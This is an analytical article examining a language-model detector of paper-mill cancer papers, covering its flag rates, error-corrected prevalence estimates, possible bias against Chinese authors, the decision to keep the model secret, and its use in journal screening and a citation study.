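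The detector flagged more than 10% of papers in three research areas: cancer biology and other fundamental research, the development and evaluation of treatments, and diagnosis and prognosis. It flagged less than 2% in epidemiology, in health systems and policy, and in survivorship and end-of-life care. The areas overlap because a paper could have several labels. A study of a gene that might predict survival and serve as a drug target could count in all three high-rate areas.

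The contrast fits investigators' reports that paper mills prefer laboratory subjects. The training data would also produce it, because the cases and controls probably differed in subject in much the same way. The detector might miss almost all the papers from a mill that specialized in surveys of cancer survivors.

### High-impact journals

The team also looked at the top 10% of journals in the corpus by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The flag rate in these journals was low in the early 2000s and reached 12% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991 papers), slightly below the rate for all journals that year.

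The top 10% is a broad group that could include more than 1,000 of the corpus's 11,632 journals. An impact factor of 3 was enough to qualify in 1999, and 7 was enough in 2021. The team recalculated the group every year, so some of the increase may come from journals that joined later rather than from changes at journals that were always in it.

Scancar and colleagues suggest that pressure on scientists to publish may be driving both the rise in impact factors and the spread of flagged papers. They conclude that mills now target better journals, and that an impact factor is a poor guide to a paper's quality. The training data make the result for top journals harder to dismiss than some of the others. More than a third of the training controls came from elite journals, so the model may have learned to associate their style with genuine work. That would have lowered the flag rate in the top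 group, yet the detector still flagged about one in nine papers there in 2022.

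## How many flagged papers are likely to be paper-mill products

The detector flagged 9.87% of cancer papers, but some of those are genuine, and it missed some paper-mill papers. The flag rate equals the true share of paper-mill papers only if the detector flagged as many genuine papers as it missed paper-mill ones. With a sensitivity of 87%, that would require a specificity of about 98.6%. If the real specificity is lower, the flag rate is an overestimate, and if it is higher, an underestimate.

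The narrow confidence interval, 9.83% to 9.90%, covers only sampling error, so it does not measure how many flagged papers are likely to be paper-mill products. Screening ten times as many papers would narrow the interval further but would not correct any mistaken flags.

### The chance that a flag is correct

The share of flagged papers that really are mill products is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the prevalence as well as on the detector:

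PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all papers that are flagged mill products. The denominator adds the share that are flagged genuine papers, so it equals the flag rate.

Scancar and colleagues estimated that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 70% of flagged papers would be mill products (a PPV of about 0.7). They must have used the error rates from the internal test, because those from the external test would give a PPV of 0.92.

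If 1,000 of 10,000 papers were mill products, the detector would flag 866 of them, along with 393 of the 9,000 genuine papers. Of the 1,259 flagged papers, 69% would be mill products.

The team's assumptions imply 1,259 flags in every 10,000 papers, or 12.6%, but the detector flagged only 9.87% of the real corpus, which is 261,245 papers instead of about 333,000. So at least one of these assumptions is wrong for this corpus. The prevalence may be below 10%, or the detector may flag a smaller share of genuine papers or catch a smaller share of mill papers than it did in the internal test. The team don't mention the mismatch in the main paper.

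### Working back from the flag rate

Instead of assuming a prevalence, one can calculate it from the observed flag rate. The flag rate is the sum of the correct and the wrong flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for decades. It comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the proportion of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the test is then no better than chance.

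The table below applies it to the cancer corpus, using the error rates from each of the two tests.

| | Internal test | External test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Estimated prevalence | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Flags that are correct | 59% | 92% |
| Wrong flags in the corpus | About 108,000 | About 21,000 |
| Mill papers missed | About 24,000 | About 35,000 |

Sensitivity is almost the same in both tests, so nearly all of the difference comes from specificity. When the share of genuine papers wrongly flagged rises by 3.5 percentage points, the number of wrong flags increases fivefold. This adds many wrong flags because most of the corpus is presumably genuine.

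The Bristol Vaccine Centre, which publishes software for this correction, warns that the correction requires exact values for sensitivity and specificity, which are very hard to obtain. The detector's internal test had only 275 controls, so its results are compatible with any specificity from about 92.5% to 97.5%. A specificity of 92.5% gives an estimated prevalence of 3.0%, with only 26% of flags correct, while 97.5% gives 8.8% and 77%. This prevalence range is about 80 times as wide as the published interval for the flag rate, and it still depends on the detector wrongly flagging ordinary cancer papers at the same rate as the controls.

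The detector was 91% accurate, and most of its errors were missed mill papers, so the remaining 9% is not its false-alarm rate. If it did flag 9% of genuine papers, about nine in ten flags would be false.

Sensitivity affects the number of missed papers more than the share of flags that are correct, and it may be well below 87% for unfamiliar kinds of mill paper. If the detector caught only half of all mill papers and had a specificity of 99%, 18% of papers would come from mills, and 92% of the flags would still be correct. Low sensitivity would therefore mean that mill papers are more common than flagged papers, but it would not make the flags less reliable.

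Results from other classifiers also give reason to doubt any exact figure. Bless and colleagues ran several methods on about 390,000 abstracts from many disciplines. One of their models, SciDeBERTa, flagged up to 20% of papers as mill products, twice the rate of another, ModernBERT, although the two had done almost equally well on labelled test papers (F1 scores of 0.926 and 0.914). They also tried a method that estimates the share of mill papers in a whole collection without classifying each paper. Its estimates reached as high as 15% for a collection with no retracted papers. Bless and colleagues concluded that such estimates can't be taken at face value but are useful for following trends.

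### What the lowest flag rates rule out

The detector flagged around 1% of cancer papers from the early 2000s. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate for those years was only about 1%.

This rules out the internal test's 4.4% for that period. Putting the two figures into the formula gives an impossible prevalence of about −4%. According to the notes to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a result below zero means that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data.

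If the 1% ceiling held for the whole corpus, the prevalence would be at least 10% and about nine in ten flags would be correct, but the ceiling may not hold for later papers. A genuine cancer paper from 2002 was less likely to have a first author in China, and its older vocabulary may have lowered its score. The detector may therefore be more likely to flag a genuine 2020 paper on the same subjects as the mill papers.

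The British flag rate of 0.9% is a better ceiling on false alarms in one respect, because it includes recent years. The flag rate for all countries except China is 3.9%, which is also below the internal test's 4.4%. The internal test therefore overstates false alarms for these countries' 2.1 million papers, four fifths of the corpus, even if none of them came from a mill. Any serious problem with false alarms is probably concentrated in particular countries and subjects.

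### Chinese papers

China matters most to the total because it accounts for 68% of the flagged papers. Nobody has measured the model's specificity for ordinary Chinese papers, and it may be lower than for other papers if the model partly responds to the authors' English. The next table shows what the 36% flag rate would mean at several levels of specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 87%.

| Specificity for genuine Chinese papers | Estimated prevalence | Flags that are correct | Genuine papers wrongly flagged |
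| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 37.5% | 91% | About 16,000 |
| 90% | 33.4% | 81% | About 33,000 |
| 80% | 23.5% | 57% | About 76,000 |
| 70% | 10.1% | 25% | About 134,000 |

The detector seems to have wrongly flagged more than 10% of the Taiwanese and Chinese controls in the internal test, so a specificity of 90% is not a pessimistic assumption. Even at 80%, nearly a quarter of Chinese cancer papers would be mill products. False alarms could explain the whole 36% only if the specificity were as low as 64%. That is far below the 96% the detector achieved on its controls, though those controls included no ordinary Chinese papers.

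A flag on a Chinese paper can be more reliable than a flag on a paper from elsewhere, even if the detector wrongly flags genuine Chinese papers much more often. Suppose it flags 10% of genuine Chinese papers and 1% of genuine papers from other countries. Then 81% of the Chinese flags would be correct, against 75% of the others, because mill papers would be about ten times as common among the Chinese papers. An honest Chinese scientist would still be ten times as likely as an honest scientist elsewhere to have a paper flagged. That disparity matters to an editor as well as the PPV, because a high PPV doesn't make it fair.

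With those two specificities, 90% for China and 99% elsewhere, the overall prevalence is 9.0% and 79% of flags are correct. If the specificities are 80% and 98% instead, prevalence is 6.2% and 55% of flags are correct. These are illustrations rather than measurements, but they are more realistic than a calculation that assumes the same specificity everywhere.

Investigators could estimate the PPV without any of these assumptions by drawing flagged papers at random and checking each one thoroughly. With 500 papers, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way. Reaching a verdict on every paper would be harder, since a paper from a mill may contain no provable error and an honest laboratory may have lost its old data. Scancar and colleagues don't report such a check.

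### The earlier estimate of 3%

Scancar and colleagues note that their flag rate is higher than an earlier estimate that 3% of biomedical papers come from mills, and that the two figures are based on different data, periods and criteria. The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature* (2025) attributes the 3% estimate to Adam Day, director of Clear Skies, a London company that develops ways to detect falsified papers. Day estimated that mills produced as many as 2% of all scientific works published in 2022 and closer to 3% in biology and medicine. He said the share might be much larger in subfields such as cancer, and he expected his figures to rise as detection improved.

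The 3% is one company's estimate of paper-mill prevalence across all of biology and medicine in a single year, while the 9.87% is a flag rate for cancer research alone, averaged over 26 years and not corrected for errors.

The gap is wider when similar years are compared. In the early 2020s, the detector flagged about 15% of each year's cancer papers. Correcting for the detector's errors gives a prevalence of 13% with the internal error rates and 17% with the external ones.

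These figures can both be right only if mills put at least two thirds of their biomedical output into cancer research. About 15% of the journal articles in the team's filtered PubMed data matched a cancer keyword, so 100 biomedical papers would include about 15 on cancer. If 13% to 17% of those came from mills, cancer would account for 2 to 2.5 of the 3 mill papers per 100. A two-thirds share seems high, given how many of the Hindawi retractions concerned other subjects. More likely, the 3% is too low, the detector flags too many genuine papers, or both.

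If the prevalence across the whole cancer corpus were instead 3%, the detector would be wrongly flagging about 7.5% of genuine papers, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. That false-alarm rate is at the limit of what is consistent with the internal test. It is also almost twice the flag rate for papers from outside China, so nearly all the excess false alarms would have to be in Chinese papers.

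Prevalence also varies widely within cancer research. The Conversation quotes Byrne's view that mills produce more than half of the papers on non-coding RNA in different cancers. It also reports that Steven Zielske, a researcher at Wayne State University, reviewed some 150 papers on one such RNA, SNHG1, and judged that most looked fake. These are expert opinions about narrow subjects, so neither is an estimate for cancer research as a whole.

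A single positive predictive value (PPV) for all flagged papers can mislead, because the share of papers that come from mills may differ between subjects. If half of the papers on a subject come from mills, 81% of the flags will be correct even at a specificity of 80%. In epidemiology, where the detector flags less than 2% of papers, the prevalence may be about 0.5%. About 70% of the flags there would then be wrong, even at a specificity of 99%.

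When Barnett's group used the detector in a later study of molecular cancer journals, Day pointed out that earlier research had found a false-positive problem and said it was unclear whether this affected the new results (许, 2026, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*). Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers flagged in that study might be genuine, but that this wouldn't change the overall trends in such a large sample.

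Barnett's reply is only partly convincing. A large sample reduces random variation but doesn't lower the false-positive rate. Trends and comparisons can still be valid if false positives are about equally common in all the groups compared. But suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of the genuine papers in one journal and 10% in another that publishes more gene studies from Chinese hospitals. The second journal can appear to have a larger share of mill papers even if it has none, however many papers the team screens.

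## What the detector has been used for since

### Screening new manuscripts

When The BMJ published the study in January 2026, three journals from one major publisher were already running the detector on newly submitted cancer manuscripts. Scancar and colleagues don't name the journals or the publisher. The detector works inside the journals' online submission systems and, according to QUT, screens manuscripts before peer review. QUT also said the team planned to extend the method to other fields.

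Staff check flagged manuscripts a second time, using their own expertise and several other tools. A person always makes the final decision, and the journals never reject a manuscript because of the score alone, only after "serious integrity findings". They don't tell authors about a flag, because a mill that knew which of its manuscripts were flagged could work out which templates to change.

Screening at this stage has a big advantage over retraction because, before accepting a paper, an editor can ask for the raw data or original images and refuse to proceed without them. After publication, the authors have less reason to cooperate, and some, like Piao and Zhang, never reply.

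A flag from the detector is more likely to be correct at a journal where a larger share of submissions comes from paper mills. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites an analysis of 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers, in which the share of suspect papers ranged from 2% at some journals to 46% at others. With the error rates from the detector's internal test, about 29% of flags would be correct at a journal where 2% of submissions come from mills, and about 94% at a journal where 46% do.

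Those authors wouldn't know why their manuscript was taking so long or why the editor wanted their raw data, and they couldn't challenge a flag that nobody had told them about. If the detector wrongly flags Chinese authors more often than others, and there is some hint of this in the internal test, they would bear most of this burden. Human review protects wrongly flagged authors from automatic rejection, but staff who know that the detector has flagged a manuscript may look harder for faults, which honest papers also contain.

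The journals could measure how well the screening works by having staff check a random sample of unflagged manuscripts alongside the flagged ones, without telling them which were which. They would then learn how many flags were right and roughly how many mill manuscripts it missed. Scancar and colleagues write that they collected no data during the pilot, so neither number can be worked out from it.

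### Keeping the model secret

The team have not released the fine-tuned model or its code, because people could misuse them to evade fraud detection. Researchers can get the list of flagged papers from Barnett "upon reasonable request".

The worry about misuse is realistic. A mill with a copy of the model could score each draft before submitting it. Since a paper's score is the average of its sentence scores, the mill could also see which sentences to rewrite. The invented knockdown paper in the earlier example had eight sentences and an average of 0.80. Lowering two of its highest sentence scores by 0.45 each would bring the average down to about 0.69, below a threshold of 0.70, even if the experiments were still fictitious.

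Secrecy will probably slow a determined mill but not stop it. The sources of the training cases are public and BERT is free, so a mill with a competent programmer could train a rough copy of the detector and test its drafts on that. There is good reason not to post the list of flagged papers online, because it effectively labels 2.6 million papers with the detector's results and would help a mill make a better copy.

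Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from rewording an abstract to see how the score changes, screening papers published after 2024, or finding out how close a paper came to the threshold. But with the list, a group that had verified several hundred honest gene studies from ordinary Chinese hospitals could look up how many of those in the cancer corpus were on the list. That would measure the false-alarm rate for the papers that matter most, without anyone running the model.

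Much of the missing testing therefore depends on which requests the team considers reasonable. The team could also offer to score papers for other researchers, or lend the model to an independent group under a confidentiality agreement. Either would allow most of the tests without giving paper mills a copy of the model.

### Who cites the flagged papers

Barnett and his colleagues next used the detector to study citations. They posted the results on bioRxiv in May 2026, and PNAS published them in October as *Suspected distortion of citations in high-impact cancer journals*. According to 许, who reported on the preprint, the team wanted to test the assumption that mill papers appear only in journals with low impact factors.

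They ran the detector on 33,159 papers that 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals published between 2012 and 2023. It flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%, about the same as the 2022 flag rate for the top tenth of journals in the BMJ study. *Nature Cancer* was the only one of the 20 without a flagged paper.

The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the unflagged ones. The difference was largest in the first few years after publication and then shrank. The flagged papers also tended to cite each other, and they had fewer readers despite their extra citations.

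Barnett's explanation is that mills cite their earlier papers, so a dishonest researcher who buys a paper also gets high citation counts. Early citations are especially valuable to a journal because the usual impact factor counts citations to papers from the previous two years. The team calculated a similar measure, the two-year citation rate, and found that mill papers may have inflated it by 10% to 21% a year at the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*.

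许 also gives a figure of 57% for that journal and for *Molecular Cancer*. Read literally, it means that 57% of the citations to each journal came from flagged papers. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% to 21%, because removing 57% of a journal's citations would more than halve its citation rate. The figure makes more sense as the share of each journal's citations that went to its own flagged papers. If about half of a journal's articles were flagged and they received 57% of its citations, they would have raised its average citations per article by about 16%. But for a well-regarded journal to have that many flagged papers, either it has a very serious problem or many of the flags are wrong.

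### What the citations add

The detector doesn't use citation or readership data, so it can't have flagged papers for being heavily cited or little read. If it had flagged papers at random, flagged and unflagged papers should have had similar citation counts. The difference in citation counts is therefore separate evidence that the flagged papers have something in common besides their wording.

Adam Day raised an objection about false positives, and Barnett replied that they wouldn't change the overall trends. That reply works better for the citation gap than for the number of flagged papers, because genuine papers flagged at random would make the gap smaller. If 40% of the flagged papers were genuine and had ordinary citation counts, the other 60% would need to average about 2.7 times the ordinary number for the whole group to average twice the ordinary number.

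The errors are unlikely to be random, though. If the detector tends to flag papers on certain subjects, the flagged papers will cite each other simply because scientists cite work on their own subject. This effect can be large. Suppose that 10% of the papers in an invented set are about non-coding RNA, and that the detector flags 60% of those and 7% of the rest, which gives the same overall rate of 12.3%. Suppose also that 80% of the references in the RNA papers are to other RNA papers, compared with 5% of the references in the rest. Scientists in this example choose references without regard to whether the detector would flag them.

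In this example, about 29% of the references in flagged papers would be to other flagged papers, compared with 11% of the references in unflagged papers, even though nobody had sold any citations. A fast-growing subject could also explain the early burst of citations, because many new papers would soon cite the recent ones. Country could have a similar effect if Chinese researchers cite each other more than their shared subjects would explain.

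Xu doesn't mention any adjustment for subject or country. Restricting the study to molecular oncology journals removes some of the differences between papers, but the same journal can publish a paper on microRNAs and another on the structure of a protein. A stricter test would compare flagged and unflagged papers on the same kind of RNA, from the same country, journal and year. If the flagged papers still cited each other much more, that would be hard to explain without some kind of arrangement.

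The readership result is harder to explain by subject, because a fashionable subject should attract readers as well as citations. Country might still explain it if the service that counted the readers has relatively few users in China. But we would expect many citations and few readers if mills were citing papers to order, so this may be the most informative result.

René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, told reporters that people who investigate research integrity had long suspected mills of inflating citations, and was delighted to see it confirmed so cleverly. "Confirmed" is a little strong, since the title of the PNAS paper uses only the word "suspected", while QUT wrote in *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* that the researchers had "uncovered" likely manipulation.

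BioMed Central, part of Springer Nature, owns both journals with the 57% figure. Its publishing director, Selene Carey, said that it was reviewing the findings and would act where appropriate. While the review was under way, Carey declined to comment on whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors. BioMed Central can ask authors for their data, so its review could also produce verdicts on a large number of flagged papers, which the detector's developers lack.

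### When mills change their wording

In March 2026 The BMJ published an editorial by Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina about the detector. Both had studied retracted mill papers. The recurrent patterns they describe are useful only while mills keep producing them. Scancar and colleagues expect mills to change these patterns as detection starts to threaten their income.

A template saved a paper mill money because a writer had to change only a few names, but a chatbot can write new sentences for every paper at almost no cost. "Knockdown of the gene inhibited the proliferation of gastric cancer cells" might become "Gastric cancer cells grew more slowly once we had silenced the gene". BERT may still recognize the second version, since it learned a good deal about related expressions in pretraining, but it was fine-tuned mostly on sentences like the first. Most of the training cases appeared between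 2013 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022, so people probably wrote the great majority of them without a chatbot.

How badly this would affect the detector depends on whether it mainly recognizes templates or subjects. If it relies on templates, it will miss many of the rewritten papers. If it relies on subjects, it will keep flagging them, because a mill still has to name the gene and the cancer, but it will also keep flagging genuine papers about the same things. A steady flag rate after 2023 would therefore not prove that the detector still works.

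*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* suggests that the change is under way, though it offers one editor-in-chief's judgement rather than a measurement. It reports that mills used to employ people with PhDs to put their articles together and that AI now writes them. It also warns that AI trained on open datasets can produce invented results with the statistical properties that reviewers expect. If so, asking for raw data will also become a weaker check.

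Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a large audit of a related problem. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million papers for references to papers that don't exist, a typical chatbot mistake.

| Year of publication | Papers with a fabricated reference |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
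| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rate rose about tenfold in a little over two years. It understates the use of AI, because plenty of AI-written papers have correct references. It is also a poor guide to how many of the papers came from mills, since an honest but careless scientist can let a chatbot invent a reference. The increase does show that the biomedical literature is changing quickly, but the detector's training examples stay the same.

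This matters more for the three journals than for the citation study. The journals are using the detector on new manuscripts, where its 87% sensitivity may no longer apply. The citation study ended with papers from 2023, so the detector was working on the kind of text it was trained on.

The developers could get a rough idea of how much chatbot rewriting weakens the detector fairly quickly. In the two main tests, the detector correctly flagged 2,937 mill papers. The developers could have a chatbot rewrite those papers' titles and abstracts without changing the content, then run the detector again and count how many it still flagged. Doing the same with the 3,336 controls it had cleared would show whether a chatbot's style makes honest papers look more or less suspicious.

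Scancar and colleagues suggest updating the model by adding newly confirmed mill papers to the training set. They would also need new controls, because if they combined mill papers from 2026 with genuine papers from before 2023, the model could learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of fraud. It would then flag papers by honest scientists who had used a chatbot to correct their English.

Retractions are also a slow source of new examples, because a journal may take years to investigate a published paper. The journals in the pilot could supply examples sooner by recording the manuscripts in which their staff find clear evidence of fabrication, including any the detector missed.
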